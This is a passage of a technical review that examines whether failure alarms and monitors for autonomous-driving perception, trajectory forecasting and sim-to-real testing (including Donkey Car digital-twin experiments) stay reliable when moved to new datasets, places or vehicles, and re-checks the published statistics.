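AUPRC and the share of bad images flagged rose in every move to another dataset. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the alarm becomes more useful on an unfamiliar dataset because the detector makes more mistakes for it to catch. However, the alarms they used for comparison show why both measures are misleading.

Two of the comparison alarms used features from outside networks, one trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs and the other to recognise types of scene. After the move from BDD to KITTI with ResNet50, these alarms had AUROCs of 0.483 and 0.493, no better than guessing. Yet their AUPRCs, 0.818 and 0.821, were about the same as the full alarm's 0.822.

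Since a useless score has an AUPRC close to the base rate, roughly 80% of the KITTI images must have counted as failures for this detector. At home in BDD the share was much lower. Even the worst possible ranking, with every failing image at the bottom, has an AUPRC of

1 + (1 − b)·ln(1 − b) / b,

where b is the base rate. One of the weak comparison scores had an AUPRC of 0.197 on BDD, which is only possible if b was at most about 0.35. The base rate therefore more than doubled, and that alone would push AUPRC up sharply.

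The detection rate probably rose because the alarm went off more readily, and AUROC limits how low the unpublished false alarm rates can be. If the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate has its usual shape, rising steeply at first and then flattening, the false alarm rate f must satisfy

f ≥ 1 + d − 2·AUROC,

where d is the detection rate. For the ResNet50 alarm in KITTI this gives at least 64%. The alarm flagged 81% of the bad images and probably about two thirds or more of the good ones. For ResNet18 the minimum is 40%. In the other direction, from KITTI to BDD, the minimum is only 11% for ResNet18 and 14% for ResNet50, so there the alarm may have remained practical.

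Rahman and colleagues also use a points system in which the detector gains 1 point for a correct decision, loses 0.5 for an incorrect one and gets 0 when it abstains because of an alarm. The detector scored higher with the alarm than without it, including on unfamiliar datasets. However, when failures are common, even an alarm that can't tell good images from bad could raise the score. If each image counts as one decision and 80% of them are failures, the detector averages −0.2 points per image with no alarm and 0 with an alarm that always sounds.

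### Do the signs of failure differ between datasets?

Rahman and colleagues tried several simpler versions of their alarm, and some transferred much better than others. With the KITTI-trained ResNet18 detector, an alarm that used only each channel's maximum had a slightly higher AUROC on KITTI than one that used only the mean (0.887 versus 0.876), but a much lower one on BDD (0.605 versus 0.831). A developer who compared the two only on KITTI would therefore have slightly preferred the one that transferred worse.

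The meaning of the detector's confidence even reversed between datasets. One comparison score was the average confidence of the detector's findings, with low confidence treated as a warning sign. For the same detector, this score had an AUROC of 0.320 on KITTI and 0.623 on BDD. An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than chance, so on KITTI the images with *higher* average confidence were more often the bad ones. An alarm designed from the KITTI result to sound at high confidence would be backwards on BDD.

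More recent work suggests the same thing, but its evidence is less direct. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026), short for Layer Feature Attention, presents an alarm that predicts whether a detector has missed any object in an image. The alarm combines features from four successive stages of a ResNet50 backbone. Early stages respond to fine detail and late ones to the content of the scene, and a small attention network learns how much weight to give each stage. Keser and Knoll tested the alarm with Faster R-CNN and with DETR, a transformer-based detector.

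The alarm's AUROC on KITTI was 0.842 with Faster R-CNN and 0.912 with DETR. On BDD100K, it was 0.716 and 0.805. With Faster R-CNN, the second stage received the most weight on KITTI (0.50) and the third on BDD100K (0.67). Keser and Knoll suggest that the late stages are more reliable on BDD100K because its weather and lighting vary so much, and this variation affects fine detail more than overall content.

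This suggests that the signs of error differ between the datasets, but the different weights could also come from the different detectors. Keser and Knoll trained a separate detector and alarm for each dataset and didn't test either alarm on the other dataset. The exact weights seem to matter only moderately. When they gave all the stages equal weight on KITTI, AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.820, but the share of error images that the alarm missed rose from 20% to 28%.

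Keser and Knoll also re-ran two earlier alarms by Yatbaz and colleagues, which use only the last stage of the backbone. One suppresses the weaker activations before classifying the image. It worked best when it suppressed 90% of them on KITTI but 75% on BDD100K, so this setting also depends on the dataset. With Faster R-CNN, the two alarms had AUROCs of 0.793 and 0.772 on KITTI and about 0.70 on BDD100K, again when trained and tested on the same dataset. Keser and Knoll's claim that their method generalises beyond KITTI means that the design works after retraining, which is useful only to a company that can label failures in every new city.

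### Forecasting collisions from positions and speeds

A predictor that uses no images might avoid some of these problems, since two cars on crossing paths are dangerous in any town. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, forecast collisions from the positions, speeds and turning rates of the vehicles in the CARLA simulator. Their tool, Foresee, analyses the log of a drive that ended safely and looks for the moments that came closest to a crash. It is meant for testing and not as an alarm in a moving car. It works in four steps:

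1. Find the vehicles that came within 10 metres of the car and the pedestrians who came within 50 metres.
2. Check which of them crossed the car's path, and how closely.
3. For those that didn't cross, make many small changes to the car's recorded speed and turning rate, and keep any road user that the car would then have passed within two metres.
4. Rank the moments by risk, putting closer approaches first where the risk is otherwise equal.

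Foresee then tests the forecasts. It cuts a short clip around each of the riskiest moments and reruns the simulation from the start of the clip with a small change, such as to the nearest vehicle's model or steering. If the car now crashes, the moment was close to failure.

Naziri and Stocco developed Foresee on a map called Town10 with two driving policies, InterFuser and TransFuser, which combine camera images with lidar (laser distance measurements). Tests of ten-second clips around up to four moments per drive produced 122 collisions in 1,811 runs when Foresee chose the moments, compared with 88 collisions when SelfOracle chose them and 53 when they were chosen at random. For InterFuser alone, Foresee's choices led to 94 collisions, about 40% of the 233 found by an exhaustive search that restarted the simulation at every second. Foresee's advantage was much smaller with TransFuser, at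 28 collisions against 23 for SelfOracle and 21 for random choice. Naziri and Stocco also trained SelfOracle on images from Town10, so this comparison doesn't test either method in a new place.

They then ran Foresee in other settings without comparing it with any other method:

| Setting | Driving system | Test runs | New failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town10 (original tests) | InterFuser | 1,116 | 94 | 8% |
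| Town10 (original tests) | TransFuser | 695 | 28 | 4% |
| Towns 01 to 04 | InterFuser | 1,307 | 176 | 13% |
| Towns 01 to 04 | TransFuser | 1,079 | 115 | 11% |
| Towns 01 and 03 | Apollo | 144 | 30 | 21% |
| Town10 in heavy rain and fog | InterFuser and TransFuser | 776 | 46 | 6% |

Apollo is an industrial driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, built from separate modules for planning and control. In five of its 30 failures, the car got stuck. The bad-weather runs changed only the weather, not the other vehicles.

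Naziri and Stocco conclude that Foresee generalises to new maps, weather and driving systems. The higher shares in Towns 01 to 04 show that it keeps finding collisions there, but not that it still picks moments better than chance, because random moments in those towns might have led to just as many. The results also vary widely with the driving system. In Town02, InterFuser crashed in 47 of 160 runs and TransFuser in 1 of 143. The experiment starts from moments that Foresee has already marked as risky, so there is no false alarm rate for any of these settings.

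Even simple geometric signs of danger may not carry over between traffic situations. Using the exhaustive search, Naziri and Stocco trained a classifier for each of five situations in Town10, such as turning left across traffic. The classifiers used distance, relative speed and time to collision to predict which encounters would end in a crash. They found between 64% and 86% of the crashes in four situations, but only 31% in the fifth. Between 12% and 41% of their warnings were correct. Crashes followed encounters at more than 150 metres in one situation and at about three metres or less in another.

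A real car would also have to use its own perception to estimate the positions of everything nearby, which CARLA supplies exactly. Those estimates could be less accurate in a new setting, since Rahman and colleagues' detectors lost about half their accuracy when moved to a different dataset.

### Monitoring forecasts of other road users

Many driving systems forecast the paths of nearby vehicles and pedestrians before they plan their own. A bad forecast can lead to a dangerous plan, so researchers have built monitors for forecasting too. They can study changes of location with *Shifts* (2021), a dataset made for that purpose from recordings by a fleet of self-driving vehicles. It has 600,000 scenes from six locations, according to *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022). The training data contain no rain or snow, and the shifted test data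 differ from the training data in location, precipitation or both.

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, used Shifts to test a new novelty score. The true future is unknown when a car makes a forecast, so they turn the problem around. They take the five seconds of movement that the car has already observed, split them in half and train a decoder (the output part of a network) to forecast the second half from the first. The car knows the right answer, so it can compute the error L immediately. The score is

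S = ‖∇ₕL‖,

the size of the error's gradient with respect to h, the values that enter the decoder's last layer. In other words, it measures how strongly the error would respond to a small change in those values. The original forecasting model stays frozen, so the monitor can't make its forecasts worse.

The test scenes included rain, sleet, snow and two cities absent from the training data, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. The score had an AUROC of 0.710, against 0.509 to 0.568 for earlier methods. But this AUROC measures how well the score separates shifted scenes from familiar ones, so flagging a shifted scene counts as correct even if the forecast was accurate. The error L, used alone as a score, had an AUROC of only 0.51, so the decoder forecast the second half about as well in new cities and bad weather as in familiar scenes. If the forecasts of the future were also about as accurate in both,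 many of the alarms would be false.

The same score behaved differently on another dataset, Argoverse. De Vita and colleagues removed all left turns, all right turns or all fast driving from the training data and tested whether the score could identify the missing manoeuvres. The AUROCs were between 0.703 and 0.792, but the unfamiliar manoeuvres often had lower scores than the familiar ones, so the published AUROCs presumably treat low scores as the warning sign. If so, an alarm based on the Shifts results, which would sound at high scores, would have had an AUROC of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. De Vita and colleagues attribute the lower scores to unstable training after so much data was removed. Whatever the cause, this is the same kind of reversal as with the detector's confidence in KITTI and BDD, and a developer could discover it only by collecting labelled examples in the new setting.

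The score was also tested on actual failures, in a simple highway simulator with a learned driving policy. One second before a collision, it had an AUROC of 0.961 at intersections and 0.958 at roundabouts, compared with 0.643 and 0.851 for an autoencoder. These are strong results, but the training and test drives came from the same simulated tasks. The Shifts experiment does change the city, but it doesn't count failures, so neither experiment measures how well the score predicts failures in a new place.

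Other monitors use the errors of past forecasts, which a car can measure a few seconds later by seeing where the other vehicle went. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when these errors stop resembling those on the training data, for example because the car has entered a kind of junction that is rare in that data. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) adds mathematical guarantees on the detection delay and on false alarms, and reports shorter delays on three real driving datasets. It also warns that a model's accuracy can drop sharply while its forecasts still look plausible and its stated uncertainty doesn't rise, which is a reason to measure errors directly. These monitors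 can raise an alarm only after some errors have happened.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, try to avoid tuning on any dataset. Their monitor uses the planner's cost, a number that rises as the situation gets more dangerous, so it ignores forecasting errors that don't matter, such as predicting that a car will go straight when it turns away. The system draws M possible futures from its own forecast and computes the cost of each. The alarm sounds if the cost of what actually happens is at least as high as all but n of the M forecast costs. Because the comparison is with forecasts for the same scene, a busy city with high costs everywhere wouldn't trigger the alarm just by being busy.

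The threshold follows from probability theory. If an anomaly means a cost in the top share p of the forecast distribution, the chance of missing one is at most

P(X > n),

where X is the number of the M samples that fall in that top share, which follows a binomial distribution. Farid and colleagues chose p = 5% and set n so that this limit was below 5%. They then labelled 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving, based on the nuPlan dataset, by eye. The monitor had a high AUROC of 0.946 and a false alarm rate of 4.2%, but it missed 13.9% of the harmful failures.

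The guarantee failed because it covers anomalies as the formula defines them, and the human labellers judged harm differently. The threshold that worked best on the labelled data corresponded to roughly the top 35% of costs. Farid and colleagues suggest using a small labelled dataset to choose p, which would bring back some of the tuning the method was supposed to remove. They also ran the monitor on recordings of human driving from nuPlan and a second dataset, nuScenes. It flagged 6.4% of the stretches in the two datasets combined, so we can't tell from this figure whether the same threshold behaves alike in both.

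## Can a simulated car's confidence predict where a physical car will fail?

The transfer tests described so far moved predictors between simulated roads or between collections of recorded images. Changing the vehicle is harder to study, because a tester has to build the same road in simulation and in the physical world, and let a real car run off it. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran the same tests on a small physical car and its digital twin, and checked whether the simulated car's predictive uncertainty indicated which tests the physical car would fail.

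The simulated car's confidence predicted the physical car's failures to some extent. The physical car failed 25 of the tests that the simulated car had passed, and the uncertainty scores flagged 21 of them. But 14 of those 21 came from one of the three networks, and the scores also flagged another 21 tests that the physical car passed. The experiment was about choosing which tests to repeat on the physical car, which is a different task from warning a car while it is driving.

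### The car and its digital twin

The car is a 1:16 scale Donkey Car with a camera and a top speed of 1.4 metres per second. It drives around a loop 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. To build the simulated twin, Stocco and colleagues imported a high-resolution photograph of the track into the simulator to reproduce its colours and proportions. They gave the simulated camera the same field of view, height and frame rate as the real one. They also calibrated the steering so that the same command turned the wheels by the same angle on both cars.

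The researchers used DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, the three network designs from the SelfOracle experiments. They trained each design once on 30 hand-driven laps of the simulated track and once on 30 laps of the physical one. All six networks could then drive 50 laps in a row without leaving the track, so poor training is unlikely to explain the later failures. However, the simulated and physical versions of each design are separate networks, so in the terms used earlier, the policy was retrained for the target setting rather than frozen.

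The uncertainty score came from Monte Carlo dropout. The simulated car used 64 passes per image and the physical car 16, which let it process about 20 images per second.

A simulator records how far a car is from the centre line, but the Donkey Car has no sensor for this. Stocco and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate the position from the camera image. They took the training images from the simulator, where the true positions were known, and used an image-translation network to make the images look like photographs from the real camera. To check the estimates, they placed the stationary car by hand along five lines across the track. The mean error was 2.34 centimetres, or about 4.5% of the track's width.

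That is accurate enough to compare the two cars' paths, but less so for judging small excursions. On the researchers' scale, the edges of the track are at −2 and +2, and a car counts as off the track beyond 2.22 in either direction. The mean error at the outer edge was 0.26, more than the 0.22 margin. A physical car that briefly put a wheel over the edge could therefore be misclassified, although one that left the track for good would not be.

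### Ordinary driving

The first comparison used 50 laps of ordinary driving per network. The steering angles had similar distributions on the simulated and physical cars, with no statistically significant difference for any network. The cars' positions on the track differed significantly, but the difference was small for DAVE-2, large for Chauffeur and negligible for Epoch. The physical car took a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often.

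The twin would have seemed almost perfect to someone who compared only the steering commands. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are noisier and harder to interpret than simulated ones, and that the physical car's wheels respond to commands after a delay that the simulator leaves out.

The uncertainty scores were significantly higher on the physical car, though the difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch. The smaller number of passes on the physical car can't explain the higher scores, because with the variance formula given earlier, 16 passes produce an average score about 5% lower than 64 passes. The cause could be the physical world itself or the different images used to train the physical car's networks.

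A threshold set on the simulated car would be unreliable on the physical one. Suppose that uncertainty scores follow a bell curve with the same spread on both cars, and that a threshold gives 5% false alarms in simulation. The same threshold would give about 7% false alarms on the physical car if scores there were 0.2 standard deviations higher, which is conventionally a small difference, and about 20% if they were 0.8 higher, which is conventionally a large one. Real scores are probably more lopsided than a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide.

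### The same tests on both cars

Since the networks didn't fail in ordinary driving, Stocco and colleagues altered the camera images while the cars were moving. They used 19 kinds of alteration, such as blur, noise, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. With three networks, this made 285 tests on each car. Another 36 tests on each car used adversarial images, which contain a pattern designed to make the network steer wrongly. Each test was one lap, so the two cars drove 642 laps.

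Software also altered the physical car's images before they reached the network. In the fog tests, for example, the room was clear and software added the fog to the images. The tests therefore can't show how the car would cope with real weather, but they do let both cars face the same alteration, which would be hard to arrange with real fog.

Stocco and colleagues scored each lap for severity. A lap without a failure scored 0. If the car left the track but recovered, the score was

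1 + (5 − k),

and if it left the track for good, the score was

10 + (5 − k),

where k is the section of the track in which it failed, numbered from 0 to 4. The worst possible score is 15, for a car that leaves for good in the first section.

The two cars had the same severity score in 165 of the 285 tests with altered images (58%). The physical car did worse in 76 (27%) and the simulated car in the other 44 (15%). Requiring identical scores is strict, because a car that fails just one section later than the other gets a different score. For many purposes, whether the two cars agree on passing or failing matters more.

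The study doesn't include a table of passes and failures, but one can be derived from its other counts. Here a pass means a lap without leaving the track at all.

| | Physical car passed | Physical car failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passed | 61 | 25 |
| Simulated car failed | about 18 | about 181 |

(The second row is approximate because the study gives the number of simulated passes as 88 in one place and 86 in another.)

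The two cars either both passed or both failed in about 85% of the tests, compared with the 59% we would expect if their results were unrelated, given how often each car failed. The severity scores therefore differed mostly because one car failed earlier or more seriously than the other, and less often because only one of them failed.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, review 235 studies and ask researchers to publish this kind of table for paired simulated and physical runs. They point out that if only the simulated car fails, engineers may waste time on a problem that doesn't exist, and if only the physical car fails, the simulator has given them false confidence.

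The physical car failed about 91% of the tests that the simulated car failed, and 29% of the tests that the simulated car passed. A simulated failure was therefore a fairly reliable predictor of the physical result here, and more reliable than a simulated pass.

### Blur and brightness account for most of the difference

Stocco and colleagues conclude that the altered images caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the physical car than on the simulated car. Their results support the claim about severity much more strongly. The physical car failed 206 of the 285 tests and the simulated car failed 197. With Epoch, the physical car failed less often (72 tests against 77). But the physical car left the track for good in 191 tests, compared with 152 for the simulated car.

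Adding up the results for the three networks shows where this increase came from.

| Alteration | Tests per car | Passed: simulated | Passed: physical | Left for good: simulated | Left for good: physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 | 21 | 36 |
| Lower resolution or distortion | 45 | 30 | 35 | 6 | 8 |
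| All | 285 | 88 | 79 | 152 | 191 |

Of the 39 additional cases in which the physical car left for good, 36 came from blur or from changes in brightness, contrast or saturation. For the other three groups, the twin predicted the overall failure rate well. Blur and the other image changes may have affected the physical car more because a real camera on a moving car already produces some blur and uneven lighting, which the artificial alterations make worse. The tests don't show whether this is what happened.

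The weather results are weak evidence that the simulated car matches the physical one. Both cars failed nearly all the weather tests, and almost any two cars that drove badly in snow would have agreed as closely. Milder weather would have been a better test.

The adversarial images had the opposite effect. The two cars had the same severity score in 20 of the 36 tests, and the simulated car did worse in the other 16. With Chauffeur, the physical car passed all 12 tests, while the simulated car passed four. DAVE-2 failed every test on both cars. Stocco and colleagues think the variability of real images makes adversarial patterns less effective, and they suggest that testers can rely on simulation alone for attacks of this kind. That would be a cautious choice if the results held elsewhere, but they come from one attack method and one track.

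Some tests were harder in the physical world and others were easier, so a tester can't correct the twin's results by adding a fixed safety margin.

### Choosing physical tests by simulated uncertainty

Physical tests are slow, so testers would like to skip those the physical car will pass. Stocco and colleagues tried to do this for the 86 tests with altered images that the simulated car had passed. They computed the simulated car's average uncertainty during each test and selected the tests with above-median uncertainty to repeat on the physical car. They then compared this selection with the physical car's actual results.

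Here a correct selection is a test that the physical car failed, and a false alarm is a selected test that it passed.

| Network | Simulated passes | Physical failures among them | Tests selected | Correct selections | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 37 | 16 (43%) | 18 | 14 | 88% | 19% | 78% |
| Chauffeur | 30 | 8 (27%) | 15 | 6 | 75% | 41% | 40% |
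| Epoch | 19 | 1 (5%) | 9 | 1 | 100% | 44% | 11% |
| All | 86 | 25 (29%) | 42 | 21 | 84% | 34% | 50% |

Half of the 42 tests that the uncertainty rule selected were physical failures, compared with 29% of all tests. Selecting 42 tests at random would have found about 12 failures on average, so the rule found about 1.7 times as many.

Precision differs greatly between the networks, mostly because their failure rates differ. The rule always selects about half of a network's tests, however few of them are failures. Epoch failed only one test, so its best possible precision was one in nine, compared with 53% for Chauffeur and 89% for DAVE-2. Epoch's low precision therefore doesn't show that its uncertainty scores were bad.

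Epoch's perfect detection rate doesn't show that the confidence scores predicted failures well, because a random selection of nine tests would have included its single failure 47% of the time. Chauffeur's result is weak evidence that the scores helped, because a random selection would have caught four of the eight failures on average, and six or more about 11% of the time.

The result for DAVE-2 is much stronger. A random selection would have caught about eight of its 16 failures, and the chance that it would have caught 14 or more is below one in 20,000. This calculation assumes the 37 tests are independent, but they are not. For example, five of them may use the same alteration at different strengths, and such tests probably have similar uncertainty scores and results. The evidence is therefore weaker than the calculation suggests, but luck still seems an unlikely explanation.

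The study does not report an AUROC for the selection. If the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate has its usual shape, the rates in the table imply an AUROC of at least 0.84 for DAVE-2 and at least 0.67 for Chauffeur.

The rule missed four of the 21 failures in which the physical car left the track for good, or 19%. Two were with DAVE-2 and two with Chauffeur. Stocco and colleagues describe this as missing just 5% of such failures, but 5% is the four misses as a share of all 86 tests. The rule caught all four of the milder failures, in which the car recovered.

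They also tried the simulated car's position on the track as the score and found it ineffective, though they give no figures. This is somewhat surprising, since a car that almost leaves the track in simulation seems likely to leave it in reality. One reason may be that the car steers by the mean of all the dropout passes, so strong disagreement between them would raise the uncertainty score before it affected the driving.

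The researchers excluded steering angles from the selection test because their distributions didn't differ between the simulated and physical cars. That isn't a good reason, because a score with the same distribution on both cars could still predict which tests end in failure. They also chose uncertainty after trying another score on the same laps, so its measured success may be slightly too high.

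### Would a simpler rule have worked as well?

The uncertainty scores may mostly reflect the kind of alteration. The counts for blur and brightness allow a partial check. With DAVE-2, the simulated car passed 15 tests with blur and the physical car passed only seven, so the physical car failed at least eight tests that the simulated car passed. The same calculation for each network, and for brightness, contrast and saturation, gives at least 21 such failures.

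The simulated car passed 39 tests in these two groups. A tester who repeated only those 39 would have caught at least 21 physical failures, as many as the uncertainty rule caught with 42 tests.

This simpler rule relies on hindsight, because nobody could have known from the simulator alone that blur and brightness would cause most of the trouble. The uncertainty rule needs no physical results, which is an advantage the first time a car is tested. Once a tester has some physical results, though, it isn't clear that uncertainty adds anything. To find out, one would have to check whether, among tests with the same kind and strength of alteration, those with higher uncertainty were the ones that failed. Stocco and colleagues don't report such a comparison. The same doubt applies to SelfOracle's results in simulated weather, where the alarm may have detected the snow rather than the coming failure.

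The strength of the alteration is another obvious predictor to compare with uncertainty. A tester could repeat the tests with the strongest alterations that the simulated car still passed. Choosing tests this way would take no extra work, and the study doesn't show whether uncertainty predicts failures better.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, take the idea of learning from the test's description further, but with two simulators and no physical car. One simulator is fast and crude, and the other is slower and more realistic. Their method works as follows:

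1. Run a sample of traffic scenarios in both simulators and record whether they agree on passing or failing.
2. Train a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's settings, such as the speed of the car and the distance at which a pedestrian steps out.
3. Choose how confident the classifier must be before the tester relies on the fast simulator.
4. Search for failures, running each new scenario in the fast simulator if the classifier is confident enough and in the realistic one otherwise.

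They tested it with two driving systems in three traffic situations. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures, confirmed in the realistic simulator, as a search that used only that simulator. It also used 31% fewer runs of that simulator. They then replaced the classifier with a random choice between the simulators and concluded that the gain came from the classifier, not merely from having a second simulator. The Donkey Car study has no such experiment, but its published counts allow the comparison with random selection above.

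In principle, the physical Donkey Car could replace the realistic simulator. But the classifier needs examples of agreement and disagreement to learn from, so somebody would first have to run many physical tests. Physical tests are also much more expensive than realistic simulation, so the cost of collecting those examples would matter more. Sorokin and colleagues report that their fast simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the realistic ones.

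### How much time would the rule save?

Stocco and colleagues estimate that selecting tests by uncertainty saves about 13 hours of physical testing, at an average of five minutes per test. This can't be right, because all 86 tests would take only 7.2 hours. The rule skips 44 tests, which saves about 3.7 hours.

The likely cause is a calculation error. The study gives savings of 4.28 hours for DAVE-2, 4.17 for Chauffeur and 4.39 for Epoch. Applying each network's percentage saving to 100 tests produces these figures, but the networks had 37, 30 and 19 tests.

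Skipping tests based on their uncertainty scores missed four of the 25 failures, while skipping the same number at random would have missed about 13. This comparison is the useful measure of how good the scores are. The 51% saving is correct, but a rule that uses the median skips half of the tests by design, however good the scores are.

A tester could save much more time by accepting the simulated failures without repeating those tests on the physical car. The simulated car failed about 199 of the tests with altered images, and skipping the repeats would save more than 16 hours. About 18 tests that the physical car can pass would be wrongly recorded as failures, but that may be acceptable for a safety check.

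### From choosing tests to warning a driver

In ordinary driving, the physical car had higher uncertainty scores than the simulated one even when it drove safely, so the level of uncertainty didn't carry over. The order of the scores was still partly useful for selecting tests, because tests with higher uncertainty in simulation were more likely to end in a physical failure. This was clear for DAVE-2 and may also have been true for Chauffeur. Using the median takes advantage of this pattern because it depends only on the order of the scores.

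An alarm in a moving car needs a threshold set in advance, because it can't wait to rank all its scores and pick the top half. The scores' values therefore matter as well as their order. For DAVE-2, the median score was 0.01088, which Stocco and colleagues call a good cut-off for estimating what the physical car will do, though they didn't try it on new tests.

The rule uses one average score for a whole simulated lap. This score can suggest that a physical car will struggle with blurred images, but it can't predict at which bend the car will leave the track, as an alarm would need to.

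The selection test uses the simulated car's uncertainty, while an alarm would use the physical car's own. Stocco and colleagues measured uncertainty on the physical car and compared it with the simulated car's in ordinary driving, but they don't report how well it predicted the physical car's failures. Running the score on board seems feasible, since the car processed about 20 images per second with 16 passes on each, but whether it would have given useful warnings is unknown.

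The simulated and physical DAVE-2 networks were trained separately on different images, which makes it even harder to say what was transferred. One network's uncertainty predicted the other's failures, a more impressive result than if a single network had driven both cars. This suggests that the conditions that make one network uncertain are also difficult for a second network with the same design. But it doesn't show that a predictor tuned on one policy in simulation would still work after an engineer moved both the predictor and the policy to a physical car.

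Chance also affects the results, since each car drove only one lap per test. A physical car that can barely handle the conditions might leave the track on one lap and stay on it the next, for example because the light in the room has changed or the battery is weaker. Some of the 25 failures that the simulator missed could be of this kind, and no simulator score could be expected to predict them. Repeating some of the tests several times would show how many are.

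The evidence comes from one car on one short track without traffic, and Stocco and colleagues accept that the results may not hold elsewhere. They chose the Donkey Car because it was the only small platform that met all their requirements, including a matching simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues found small vehicles or robots in only nine of the 235 studies they reviewed, and they note that results from such vehicles don't automatically apply to full-size cars. They also call for studies that compare ways of selecting physical tests, including random selection, on data not used to develop the method. One later study with a small vehicle, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), compares four test settings that range from pure simulation to real driving.

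Other follow-up work has tested predictions on a digital twin instead of the physical car. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines the results of two general-purpose simulators to predict when a lane-keeping network will fail in the digital twin of a small car, and reports that the predicted failure probabilities were highly correlated with the actual ones in the twin. Testing on a twin is cheaper, but it can miss physical failures. In the Donkey Car tests with altered images, 25 of the 206 physical failures happened in tests that the twin had passed, so even a perfect prediction of the twin's behaviour would have missed about one physical failure in eight.

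## Why do simulated and physical cars differ, and does a more realistic simulator help?

Stocco and colleagues carefully matched their digital twin to the physical Donkey Car, but some of the physical car's failures still did not appear in the simulation. Anyone tuning a failure predictor in simulation needs to know where such differences come from, because a predictor can detect some of them but not others.

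Most of the research on why simulated and physical cars differ tests driving policies, not failure predictors. Only one of the experiments below tests a predictor that watches a vehicle while it drives, and it used cars a tenth of normal size.

### What a camera-based score can detect

Lambertenghi and colleagues, who compared four ways of testing one small vehicle, attribute the reality gap to two sources. The perception gap is the difference between what simulated and real sensors measure, including differences in surface appearance, lighting and sensor noise. The actuation gap is the difference in how the two vehicles respond to the same command. Together they produce a behaviour gap, which is a difference in how the two vehicles drive.

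The perception gap directly affects a camera-based score, because a new floor texture or a grainy image can raise the reconstruction error even if it doesn't affect how the car drives.

The actuation gap doesn't show in the camera image at first. If a Donkey Car's wheels respond a tenth of a second late at its top speed of 1.4 metres per second, the car travels 14 centimetres before they turn. The delay doesn't change the image that led to the command, so the score doesn't change either. A slippery floor or a weak battery would have a similar effect. The score can rise only after the car has drifted far enough for the camera to see the road from an unusual position. Predictive uncertainty has the same limitation because it doesn't depend on how the car carries out the policy's commands.

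When a developer moves a predictor from simulation to a physical car, unfamiliar images should therefore tend to cause false alarms, while unfamiliar vehicle dynamics should tend to cause late or missing alarms.

### Four ways to run the same test

Lambertenghi and colleagues used a Donkey Car with a camera and a depth sensor, which they call LiDAR, and built a digital twin of it. Infrared cameras around the room tracked the physical car's position to within a millimetre. They ran the same driving tests in four arrangements:

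- In software-in-the-loop testing, everything is simulated. The simulator produces the sensor data and moves the car.
- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the physical car drives around the room but the policy sees only simulated images. The tracking system sends the car's position to the simulator, which renders the view from there.
- In mixed-reality testing, the physical car drives and the policy sees its real sensor data, with virtual objects such as obstacles added.
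- In real-world testing, the car, the sensor data and the obstacles are all physical.

One of the two driving systems tested was a camera-based DAVE-2 network trained on 50 laps of physical driving. The other was a modular system that finds obstacles by grouping points from the depth sensor, then plans a path around them. It gets the car's position from the tracking system.

All four arrangements used the same DAVE-2 network, so the policy was frozen, unlike in the earlier Donkey Car study. Also unlike in that study, the simulated images were the unfamiliar ones for the network.

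The first room had a four-metre-square track. In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight sections where the car could detect them in time. In the hard scenario, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after the bend. A second room had a different track, a different floor colour and a more cluttered background. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving the lane.

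| System and scenario | Real world | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
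| Depth sensor, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

Full simulation predicted failures for the camera system in the hard scenario, where the physical car always succeeded, and successes in the second room, where the physical car always failed. Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every row.

### Which part of the gap mattered?

Lambertenghi and colleagues also measured the two parts of the gap separately. They measured the actuation gap by sending matching commands to the simulated and physical cars, and the perception gap by comparing sensor data from matching positions.

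| Difference from the physical car or its sensors | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven (2.87 m on the physical car) | 0.87 m more | 0.01 m less | as vehicle-in-the-loop |
| Radius of left turns (1.79 m) | 0.81 m less | none | as vehicle-in-the-loop |
| Radius of right turns (1.14 m) | 0.16 m less | none | as vehicle-in-the-loop |
| Braking distance (0.18 m) | 0.02 m less | 0.05 m more | as vehicle-in-the-loop |
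| Similarity of camera images with obstacles (1 = identical) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Mean error in depth | 0.11 m | 0.11 m | 0.04 m |

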